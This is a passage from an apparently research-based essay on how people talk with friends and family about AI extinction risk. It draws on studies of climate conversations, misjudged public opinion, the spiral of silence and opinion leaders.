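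The difference may matter less for policy, however. In McGrath's small study, conversations shifted people's views on political priorities more than their willingness to change their own lifestyles. If climate conversations work mainly through politics, the lack of personal steps matters little for AI conversations, as long as the speaker can suggest a political one, such as writing to a legislator. AI conversations are still somewhat less promising, because a listener who distrusts politics has nothing else to try.

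### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract from harm that AI already does. If so, talking to friends about AI risk would have a downside. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim at the University of Zurich in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

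The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

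Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

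This is good evidence that an individual can worry about both. It covers only ratings given right after reading headlines, so it cannot rule out an effect that builds up over months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence also doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A friend who talks about extinction has little influence over those, so distraction seems a small worry for private conversations.

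### How far a message moves people

How much people's views change seems to depend on how much they read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms of AI, and their views on AI shifted substantially within a single session. Another 718 participants read neutral explanations, and it made little or no difference whether these described AI in human terms. A speaker may therefore not need to worry much about saying that an AI "thinks" or "wants".

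The Clearer Thinking survey found much less movement. About half of its respondents read a one-sentence definition of each of 16 problems, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, ranked 13th of the 16 across the whole sample, even though about half had read the longer description. But these descriptions were much shorter than a set of articles, and only one of the 16 was about superintelligence.

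Talking with a friend could be more or less persuasive than having them read a message. In a conversation, the listener can interrupt with objections. When the first round of the AI Impacts poll presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Without the counterarguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. But a speaker who is ready for the usual objections can answer them, while a list of counterarguments leaves them unanswered. The speaker can also come back to the subject later, and the listener knows them and may trust them.

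### Studies of people talking about AI risk

No published study appears to have measured what people believe after a friend or relative discusses AI risk with them. The closest evidence comes from public events, debates between experts, and interviews.

Kestin and Soares twice surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered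 them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

The result suggests that newcomers can change their views even when they hear objections. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their estimates before it began were already ten times the AI researchers' median. There was no control group, the second survey took place the same evening, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. Most of the audience also only listened to a conversation.

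People who start with firm views may be much harder to persuade. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics in April and May 2023 to work out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. Long discussion did not bring the two groups close to agreement.

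One-on-one interviews with 97 AI researchers had a more lasting effect. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and a typical friend wouldn't have prepared the arguments as the interviewer had.

The table rates how well the main climate findings carry over to AI risk.

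| Climate finding | Transfer to AI risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who are worried talk about the issue more | Well | This should hold for almost any worry |
| A single short message has a small effect | Well | Headlines and short arguments about AI also moved people only a little |
| A friend can persuade a skeptic to give the issue a higher priority | Partly | AI divides the parties less, but nobody has tested this with friends |
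| People who discuss the issue are later more anxious | Partly | AI offers fewer personal steps to relieve the fear, but the link is untested |
| Talking teaches people that scientists agree, which raises worry | Poorly | AI researchers disagree, and their median estimate can reassure people |
| Small effects build up over several years | Poorly | There may not be enough time |

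## Finding out what other people already think

Someone who wants to raise AI risk needs some idea of what the listener already believes, and people are often bad at guessing this. Psychologists call a belief about what other people believe a second-order belief. When a whole group shares the same mistaken second-order belief, they call it pluralistic ignorance. Often most of the group holds a view while thinking that few others do. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) cites an example from the 1970s, when most white Americans supported desegregation but believed that most others wanted segregation.

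### How researchers measure the error

The basic method has three steps:

1. Ask a representative sample for their own view, which gives the true share who hold it.
2. Ask people to guess what percentage of the population holds that view.
3. Subtract the true share from the average guess.

For example, *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports that 67% of Americans in 2021 supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies that would fund cuts to other taxes. People's average guess of that support was 36.6%, which was 30.4 percentage points too low.

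The same subtraction works for one person. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Mexican who guesses that 20% of Mexicans believe the climate is not changing. Only 2% do, so this person's score is +18.

The result means little unless both questions use the same words. Sparkman and colleagues took the true shares from separate Yale polls, but the same company ran those polls and their own survey in the same year, and the descriptions of the policies were identical. For worry, however, respondents guessed how many Americans were worried about "climate change", while Yale had asked about "global warming" and found 66%. Another poll that used "climate change" found 72%, so the mismatch probably made respondents' error look smaller than it was.

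### How far people misjudge opinion on climate change

Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 US adults in April and May 2021 to guess what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies. Actual support was between 66% and 80%, but the guesses averaged between 37% and 43%. Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of respondents guessed too low.

Education barely helped. People with 12 years of school but no diploma were off by 28 points on average, and people with doctorates by 27. Politics made more difference, with the very liberal off by 22 points and the very conservative by 33. Respondents were no better at guessing opinion in their own state than in the whole country, which suggests that people's sense of what their neighbors think may also be unreliable.

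Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, found that respondents to six surveys in the United States and China misjudged other people's opinions in two ways. Their guesses leaned toward their own opinion, so those who accepted global warming gave higher estimates of acceptance than those who did not. On most questions, though, both groups guessed too low. Even congressional staffers, who have good reason to know what voters want, underestimated public support for regulating carbon dioxide, whether or not they supported it themselves.

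Mildenberger and Tingley also asked people to write down how believers or disbelievers in climate change would explain their views. Both camps attributed much the same reasons to each side, so people may understand why others disagree with them better than they know how many do. But the study compared the two camps' answers only with each other, not with the reasons believers and disbelievers actually give.

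"Projection" is psychologists' term for estimating other people's views by starting from one's own. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, looked for it in survey data from 125 countries on whether people would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change. On average, respondents underestimated how willing others in their country were by 28.7 points, and guesses were higher in countries where more people were willing. Powdthavee and Geiger call this "social projection with a systematic downward bias", meaning that people start from their own view and then guess too low.

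A comparison between countries is weak evidence for projection, because people in more willing countries would also guess higher if they simply noticed what those around them thought. Mildenberger and Tingley's surveys are stronger evidence, since people in the same country guessed differently depending on their own opinion.

The table shows some of the measured errors.

| View | Share who hold it | Average guess | Error (points) | Source |
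|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports renewable energy on public land, US | 80% | 43.4% | −36.6 | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Supports a carbon tax, US | 67% | 36.6% | −30.4 | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Supports a Green New Deal, US | 66% | 37.9% | −28.1 | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Is worried about climate change, US | 66% | 43.3% | −22.7 | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Thinks humans at least partly cause climate change, Brazil | 88% | 67.2% | −20.8 | Geiger, Köhler and colleagues |
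| Thinks humans at least partly cause climate change, Indonesia | 71% | 63.5% | −7.5 | Geiger, Köhler and colleagues |

Some of this may have little to do with climate change. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues note that people generally overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. Someone who has no idea and guesses a number near the middle will underestimate any large majority. The paper's results from China fit this pattern. In China, 64% of people thought humans were partly responsible for climate change, and respondents guessed 29 points too low. Another 23% thought humans were mainly responsible, and respondents guessed 17 points too high.

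That can't fully explain the American results. A cautious guess between the truth and 50% would still have been above 50%, but Americans' average guesses were below it, so they mistook a majority view for a minority one. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that news coverage and local surroundings contribute, although the differences they found were small. Residents of the states that voted most heavily for Joe Biden were off by 25.5 points, compared with 28.1 in the states that voted most heavily for Donald Trump. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people's perceptions of public opinion lagged decades behind actual opinion, especially when opinion had changed recently and policy had not.

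### Whether correcting the error gets people talking

According to spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer. If that's right, telling them how many people actually share their view should lead more of them to speak up.

Geiger and Swim tested this at Pennsylvania State University. In their first study, 305 students who did not doubt climate change imagined that the conversation turned to the weather while they were working on a group project in the library. They rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who had said six weeks earlier that most fellow students were concerned about climate change averaged −0.23, and those who had said that most were doubtful averaged −0.85. Students' beliefs about the American public made no detectable difference.

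The second study was an experiment with 194 students, this time including doubters. They came to a classroom in groups and gave their opinions on climate change with electronic clickers. The experimenter then showed them a fake graph of the class's answers. In some sessions it showed that most of the class was concerned, and in others that most were unconcerned. The students then learned that they were about to discuss climate change in small groups, and rated how willing they were to take part.

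Concerned students were more willing to talk when they believed that their classmates were concerned too, partly because they expected to seem more competent. Whether they expected to seem likeable did not explain the effect. Doubters became less willing to talk when the graph showed a concerned class.

The experiment is weaker evidence for correcting people's beliefs than it first appears. Every group saw a graph, so the experiment compares students who were told that the room agreed with them with students who were told that it did not. The whole effect could come from the "unconcerned" graph putting students off. Everyone in a session also saw the same graph. Each session had 11 to 24 students, so at most 17 sessions were split among the four versions of the experiment, but the analysis appears to treat all 194 students as independent cases. A couple of unusually talkative classes could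 have affected the result.

Geiger, Köhler and colleagues ran a much larger test with real figures, surveying 3,653 adults in 11 countries in September and October 2022. Participants first guessed how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change. The control group later saw a reminder of their guess. The other group saw the reminder and then the true figure from a YouGov poll, which ranged from 71% in Indonesia to 88% in Brazil.

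The true figure had little effect on people who believed in human-caused climate change. Their willingness to express an opinion on it to compatriots they did not know rose by a twentieth of a standard deviation (δ = 0.05). Under the researchers' model, there is a 90% probability that the true effect lies between −0.02 and 0.11 (the 90% credible interval). If half of the control group were willing to speak up, an effect of 0.05 would raise that to about 52%. The study found strong evidence that the figure did not affect people's willingness to change their lifestyle, their support for government action, or their belief that the country's citizens could prevent the worst of climate change together.

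Geiger, Köhler and colleagues argue that even a small effect on speaking could matter, because each person who speaks makes the view look more common, which encourages others to speak. But the interval for that effect includes zero, and they did not measure whether people who spoke up led others to do the same.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is that Geiger and Swim invented their figures, which made it possible to show a majority as a minority. A true figure can shift people's guesses only as far as the real number. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues found that the real figure raised guesses about the public by 10.8 points. So people probably took in the information, at least in Brazil, but it gave them little reason to act differently.

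One likely reason is that they had never thought they were in the minority. In all 11 countries, the average guess was already above 60%. Someone who thought 67% of people held a view, and then learns that 88% do, had no reason to feel isolated before. Americans' guesses about support for climate policy were below 50%, so giving the true figure might have more effect there, because supporters would learn that they are in the majority.

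It also matters whose opinions the figures describe. The Penn State students learned what the people in the room thought and were about to talk with them, while the 2022 respondents learned what their whole country thought and imagined talking to strangers. The students' beliefs about the American public did not predict their willingness to talk, so a national figure may be the wrong information to give people. Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate its size, so the student experiment was likely to show a larger effect than a study of thousands.

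Another test with real figures also had disappointing results. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026), in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, surveyed 2,801 Germans before the 2021 federal election and 2,019 of them again about two weeks later. Half saw a page of real poll results, including one showing that 84% thought the government was doing too little to protect the climate. Their guesses about public opinion were still higher in the second survey, but their own attitudes and intentions barely moved. Barnfield and colleagues also criticize experiments that use invented figures, because they mislead participants and no honest campaign could copy them.

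Telling worried friends that most people agree with them is easy, and on many questions it's true, but it probably won't do much on its own to get them talking.

### Whether people misjudge opinion on AI

People who worry about AI may underestimate how many others do. Concern rose quickly in 2023 and American law has not caught up, and people's picture of public opinion is most likely to be out of date under those conditions. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that considers reducing extinction risk a top priority, admitted to this error in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). But that is one anecdote, from people who follow the subject unusually closely.

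The closest systematic evidence suggests the opposite. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less inclined to adopt it themselves. If that is typical, people who dislike AI already think many others agree with them, while enthusiasts feel alone. Finding out what others actually think would then make AI seem more popular.

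These were small studies about using AI, and someone can enjoy a chatbot while fearing what later systems might do. The result therefore doesn't show which way people misjudge opinion on AI risk, but it does show that we can't assume they err in the same direction as they do on climate change.

Published surveys appear to have asked people for their own views on AI, but not to guess how many others expect an AI catastrophe or want AI regulated. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 48.6% of 2,519 US adults saw AI as highly risky for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. The 34.7% figure reflects how much danger respondents think the average American faces, not what they think the average American believes. On regulation, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes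 a survey in which 65% said the government had done too little and 8% too much.

If people's guesses about public opinion skew toward 50%, they will underestimate the share of Americans who want independent safety standards for AI companies (86%) and overestimate the share of voters who think extinction is likely (27%). A worried person who heard the second figure would then learn that fewer people agree with them than they thought.

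A survey could settle this fairly cheaply:

1. Ask a representative sample whether they agree with several statements about AI, including some popular ones and some that few people accept.
2. Ask the same people, in the same words, to guess what percentage of Americans agree with each. Half of them should guess before giving their own view, in case the order affects the answers.
3. Ask whether they have talked to anyone about AI risk in the past month, and whether they held back when they wanted to.

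A survey of about 1,000 people would be enough. It would measure the share who hold a view to within about three percentage points, and the average guess of that share to within about two, so an error as large as those Americans make about each other's climate views would be easy to detect.

Finding out whether correcting the error makes people speak would be much more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

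2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 6,300

people in each group. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues had about 1,700. Studying friends and family would also take a different design, because nobody knows the true share among a respondent's own friends. Researchers would have to recruit real pairs, as McGrath did for climate change, and have each person guess the other's answers.

### Asking first, and quoting polls accurately

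A speaker can ask the listener instead of waiting for that survey. Polls are a poor substitute for asking. If 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, a speaker who assumes that a randomly chosen American sees such a risk will be wrong 37% of the time.

Knowing how someone votes hardly helps in guessing what they think about AI risk. Eom and colleagues found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans saw AI as highly risky for society. Age helps slightly more, as 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 gave that answer, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 22% of both Democrats and Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, compared with 7% and 6% for immigration. Many people evidently don't see AI as a partisan issue yet, so a speaker who infers their views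 from their party is likely to be wrong.

It makes sense to ask what a friend thinks before mentioning any poll. In Geiger and Swim's experiment, doubters became less willing to talk when they thought the others in the room disagreed with them. A friend who first hears that most Americans are worried may likewise keep their doubts to themselves, and the speaker will think they agree. An open question, such as "What do you make of the recent news about AI?", leaves more room for a surprising answer than "Aren't you worried?"

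When a poll comes up, its exact wording matters. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited. Second Raven points out in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* that the two pollsters had asked different questions, yet both results were presented as what the American public thinks. A speaker could cite whichever result suited them, but a listener who knew the other one would have good reason to stop trusting the speaker.

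People repeating a poll result can also easily misstate how strong the answers were. In a 2023 poll of 20,810 US adults, YouGov found that 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned. It is accurate to repeat this as "nearly half are concerned", but not as "nearly half are very worried". Respondents had also just answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about pausing its development, which may have made them more anxious. In a more recent result, from September 2026, about six in ten Americans told pollsters there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That wording is clumsier than "most people think AI will kill us", but a listener who looks up the poll will find that it is accurate.

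If the Penn State results carry over, the opinions of people the listener knows may matter more than any of these numbers. A speaker who has asked several mutual friends for their views can share them, provided the friends don't mind.

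## Deciding whether to speak up

Someone who knows or guesses what a friend thinks about AI risk still has to decide whether to bring it up. *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), by the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, sets out the best-known theory of why people keep quiet.

### How the spiral works

The theory has four steps:

1. People fear isolation. Staying in the group matters more to them than their own judgment.
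2. They therefore keep track of which opinions are common and which are gaining ground, using what they hear around them and in the media.
3. People who think their view is winning voice it confidently. People who think theirs is losing become less sure of themselves and say less.
4. Everyone now hears the first view more often and the second less often, so the first seems even more dominant. More people on the losing side fall silent, and the process repeats.

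When people expect opinion to shift, their willingness to speak up depends more on where they think it is heading than on where it stands now. In January 1971, West Germans were about evenly split over recognizing East Germany, and each side tended to think it had the majority. But 70% of supporters expected support to grow over the next year, while only 29% of opponents expected opposition to grow. Noelle-Neumann thought expectations like these explained why left-wing Germans were more willing to speak out.

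### How strong the effect is

Noelle-Neumann measured willingness to speak by asking people whether they would join in if passengers on a long train journey were discussing a controversial subject. Her institute surveyed samples of 1,000 to 2,000 West Germans, mostly in 1971 and 1972, on 12 topics such as abortion law and capital punishment.

Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany, 53% of those who welcomed it would have discussed it on the train. Only 28% of those who saw it as a danger would have done so, even though they were the much larger group.

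Interest in politics mattered even more. Among politically interested people, 67% of those who welcomed socialism and 43% of those who feared it would have talked. Among uninterested people, the figures were 34% and 16%. Interested people on the losing side were therefore more willing to talk than uninterested people on the winning side. Age may also explain part of the gap between the two sides, since younger people were more willing to talk overall and may have been more likely to welcome socialism.

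On two topics, the losing minority was at least as willing to speak as the majority. Noelle-Neumann concluded that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" of people who no longer care about isolation.

Later researchers found a weaker effect. Griffin's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence* describes a 1997 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 17 surveys by Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan. The correlation between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to voice it was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10, which was no weaker online than offline.

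Friends and family may be an exception. The largest correlation, 0.34, was for conversations with family, friends or neighbors about "obtrusive" issues, meaning ones that people experience directly, such as rising prices. This fits the view of Noelle-Neumann's critics, who argued that the opinions of relatives and friends matter more than national opinion. But because this is the largest of several subgroup results, it is also the one most likely to be partly due to chance. It also may not apply to AI risk, because people haven't experienced human extinction directly, even if they use chatbots.

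People may be less afraid to share their views with family than with others, though they may also pay more attention to what their family thinks. In a 2022 survey of about 1,500 US residents, 45% worried about expressing their views to immediate family, and 62% worried about speaking out in their community (Gibson, 2025, *Self-censorship and the ‘spiral of silence’*).

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) surveyed active members of political communities on Reddit and analyzed 439 answers from 58 people about contentious topics they thought their community should allow. Participants rated how likely they would be to post on a seven-point scale, and the study counted any rating at or below the midpoint as silence, which is a broad definition. By this measure, people stayed silent 72.1% of the time when they believed that most members did not share their opinion.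 That figure can mislead on its own, because they also stayed silent 52.8% of the time when they believed that most members agreed with them. Being in the minority therefore accounts for at most about 19 of the 72 percentage points.

The table compares these results, with the correlations converted to percentages on the assumption that half of all people think they are in the majority and that half are willing to speak.

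| Source | Willing to speak when they think their side is winning or in the majority | Willing when they think it is losing or in the minority | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noelle-Neumann, socialism | 53% | 28% | 25 |
| Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan, 17 surveys | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 |
| Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 66 studies | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| The same, family, friends or neighbors on obtrusive issues | 67% | 33% | 34 |
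| Zhao and colleagues, Reddit | 47.2% | 27.9% | 19 |

Much of this research relies on imagined conversations, which may understate the effect. Griffin reports that when Dietram Scheufele and colleagues invited people to a real group discussion of biotechnology, perceived public opinion predicted willingness to speak much better than in the 17 surveys. Few studies have followed people long enough to observe a spiral. One exception is *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, in which Matthes used a three-wave survey about unemployment and found support for a process that develops over time.

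### When everyone drops the subject

In Noelle-Neumann's theory of the "spiral of silence", one side falls silent while the other gets louder. Writers on climate change often use the term more loosely, to mean that both sides drop the subject, including people who would have agreed with each other. TIME magazine, for example, describes a spiral in which people who hear less about a topic become less likely to bring it up. In Britain, 56% of adults rarely or never share their opinions about climate change in daily life, according to the University of Bath's *how to talk to your friends about climate action* (2025).

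AI risk probably resembles the climate version more closely. Gibson argues that a true spiral needs a committed minority that can punish people for speaking, for example by ending friendships or boycotting holiday dinners. Most people probably don't know anyone who would end a friendship over a disagreement about AI, and they are more likely to worry about seeming strange.

### The social cost of raising AI risk

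People who raise AI risk have described this worry for years. In the effective altruism forum post *How/When Should One Introduce AI Risk Arguments*, Marcel2 (2022) described struggling to bring up the subject with friends and co-workers without seeming "a bit obsessive/whacky". One commenter replied that many people think of *Terminator* and become even more dismissive. AI insiders may have the same worry. Jacob Coxon wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible".

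Coxon's resignation in September 2026 made the subject familiar, but it also drew ridicule. Hamiel (2026) called his claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, and Tenbarge (2026) used the label "AI doomerism" in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*. The AI critic Gary Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about his career, but he still dismissed such scenarios as "fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed, so a speaker who repeats it can now seem gullible as well as odd.

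The ridicule lasted into the autumn. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a left-wing technology critic's book talk why activists who fear extinction have so little connection with people who protest against data centers. The audience laughed. He also likens the people who give these warnings to preachers in his title. But people who attend such a talk are probably more skeptical than most, and columnists have reasons to be scathing that friends don't.

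The subject also seems to have become easier to raise. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) wrote that people were "finally scared enough to believe it". But many already believed it in October 2025, when 53% of the 1,770 US adults in a YouGov survey thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity (described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

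The visibility of the worry probably changed more. Worried readers could see from headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) that others shared their fear. Some headlines exaggerated, including Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), since many respondents in that poll saw only a moderate risk. By late November, a public radio segment, Roose and Newton's *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table* (2026), offered advice on having a "productive, fact-based conversation" when AI comes up at a family dinner. That advice is about AI in general, which was always easier to discuss than extinction.

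No published study appears to have measured the social penalty for raising AI risk, before or after September. The publicity probably reduced the penalty for mentioning the risk as something in the news, but it probably did less for a person who says they expect to die from AI.

### How badly people expect disagreement to go

People may also stay silent because they expect an unpleasant conversation. In *Misplaced Divides?*, Wald, Kardas and Epley (2024) tested whether such expectations are accurate. They first asked roughly 450 Americans to imagine talking for ten minutes with a stranger about one of nine topics, including abortion, climate change and belief in God. On a 0-to-10 scale combining enjoyment, learning, awkwardness and hostility, people expected the conversation to score 6.9 if the stranger agreed with them and 3.4 if the stranger disagreed.

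The researchers then had 198 people in Chicago hold such conversations in pairs. Some knew that their partner agreed with them, some knew that their partner disagreed, and some didn't know either way. Everyone predicted how the conversation would go and rated it afterward. On average, all three groups underestimated how well it would go, by 0.65 standard deviations when they expected agreement, 1.19 when they didn't know and 1.80 when they expected disagreement. The groups' actual experiences did not differ significantly.

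Observers who watched the recordings found that the pairs who disagreed spent nearly seven of the ten minutes on the topic, with very little hostility. Even though these pairs disagreed, the observers heard more agreement than disagreement from them, and people in these pairs rated their partner's opinion as closer to their own than they had expected. These findings suggest that the conversations were pleasant, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

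Talking about AI risk is most like the study condition in which people didn't know their partner's view, because political party is a poor guide to what someone thinks about AI risk. If the result also applies to these conversations, people who expect them to be awkward are probably too pessimistic.

But the result may not fully carry over to friends and relatives. Participants could rule out topics in advance, and 94 of the 198 refused at least one, so the experiment left out the conversations they dreaded most. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, points out that strangers may behave better than usual when they know researchers are watching, and that repeated political arguments with relatives are not always enjoyable.

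Wald and colleagues argue that people misjudge these conversations partly because they avoid them and so never learn how they go. This suggests another limit, because someone who has argued with the same brother for 20 years has had plenty of chances to learn, and their pessimism about him may be accurate. Pessimism about a friend with whom they have never discussed anything serious is based on less evidence.

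### Silence that needs no remedy

Some people who don't talk about AI risk are not hiding anything. Griffin notes that silence may come from shyness, lack of interest or a wish not to embarrass someone with a different opinion. Noelle-Neumann's own figures support lack of interest as an explanation, since uninterested people were reluctant to talk even when they thought their side was winning. On Reddit, silence was common even among people who thought most members agreed with them.

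Uncertainty is hard to separate from the fear of isolation. Noelle-Neumann counted doubt about one's own judgment as part of that fear, but doubt about AI risk is often reasonable because researchers disagree about the danger. People who haven't made up their minds have good reason not to tell friends and family that AI will destroy humanity, but they can still ask what others think.

Sometimes it is right to stay silent out of courtesy. A person who avoids talking about AI risk at a funeral, or with a friend who has just lost a job to automation, has probably judged the occasion well. A campaign that treats all silence as cowardice would push people into conversations they have good reasons to avoid.

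The case for speaking is strongest for someone who is interested and fairly sure of their view but keeps quiet because they assume they are alone. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room did. With one partner who agreed with them, they could resist the pressure. A friend who mentions being worried about AI may similarly help someone who has kept the same worry to themselves, although Asch's findings about judging lines may not carry over to judgments about AI risk.

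### Making a first attempt

Someone who is undecided can start by asking why they have kept quiet. If they fear a bad reaction, they can consider whether the listener has ever reacted that way and how much harm it would do. An awkward moment with an old friend will soon pass, but a reputation at work for being obsessive could do more damage. People who depend on the listener for money or housing have more to lose, so waiting may be sensible for them.

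They should also consider how strong a claim they need to make. "I've been worried by what some AI researchers are saying" commits the speaker to much less than "AI will probably kill us". It is also more accurate for someone who is unsure, and harder to ridicule.

A first attempt can be small enough that little is lost if it goes badly. The speaker could mention a recent news story to one person, in private, and ask for their opinion. The prompts that Wald and colleagues gave their participants would work well here. They cover what each person thinks and why, and then how important the issue is to them. The question about importance is especially useful for AI risk, because many people believe in the danger without giving it much thought.

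The University of Bath advises people to let friends know that they care about climate change, without trying to convince them. Someone who takes the same approach to AI risk doesn't need the full argument that Marcel2 was looking for, and can stop after a few minutes if the listener changes the subject. Even if the conversation leads to nothing more, the speaker gets some idea of how that friend reacts instead of only guessing.

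## Choosing whom to talk with

A close friend will probably listen to someone who raises AI risk, but may already agree with them. An acquaintance is harder to approach, but could raise the subject with people the speaker will never meet. The better choice depends on what the speaker wants from the conversation.

### The two-step flow

Research on this question began when Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. They published the results as *The People's Choice*. In *His Master's Voice*, Katz (2022) recalled a suspicion that the people who swayed other voters followed political news more closely than those they swayed. This idea became two-step flow theory, which holds that media messages reach many people through acquaintances who follow the subject.

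The theory's term for these acquaintances is "opinion leaders". They rarely hold a formal position. Katz (2015) describes them as ordinary people who are politically savvy, self-confident and gregarious. The essay *Ambassadors for science* gives the example of a sociable financial adviser who became the main source of advice on buying a house for a newcomer to town.

In *Personal Influence* (1955), Katz and Lazarsfeld studied everyday influence among more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois. They looked at shopping, fashion, public affairs and films separately, because someone others consult about clothes may not influence their politics. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz concluded that several later studies had largely supported the two-step flow hypothesis and considerably refined it.

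Researchers revised the theory further in the following decades. According to Katz (1987), they came to distinguish information, which people often get straight from the media, from influence, which they more often get from each other. They also found that much of the talk was between equals and that messages could pass through many steps. The sociologist Todd Gitlin objected more broadly, in *Media Sociology*, that Lazarsfeld's school looked for short-term, measurable effects on individuals and concluded from these that the media matter little to public opinion.

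Social media strengthen the objection that people no longer need a well-informed friend to pass on the news. Walter and Brüggemann (2020), in *Opportunity makes opinion leaders*, add that opinion leaders may not need the media either, if they have first-hand information. Jacob Coxon's thread illustrates both points. He wrote about companies he had worked for, and the thread spread so widely that a friend who mentions it now is probably telling people about something they have already seen. But a listener who has seen the thread may still be unsure what to think of it, and may want to hear whether someone they know takes it seriously.

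### Campaigns built on opinion leaders

Nisbet and Kotcher (2009), in *A Two-Step Flow of Influence?*, reviewed how climate campaigns could find, recruit, train and coordinate opinion leaders. They described six categories of self-identified opinion leaders. One is the "market maven", who enjoys giving shopping advice. Nisbet explained on Big Think that market mavens don't need to have bought a product to recommend it.

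They also examined two campaigns started by former US vice president Al Gore. The Climate Project trained volunteers to give versions of the slide show in his film *An Inconvenient Truth*. The We campaign aimed to recruit 10 million activists, largely online. Its director wanted people who "talk to five times as many people a day as the typical person", according to Big Think.

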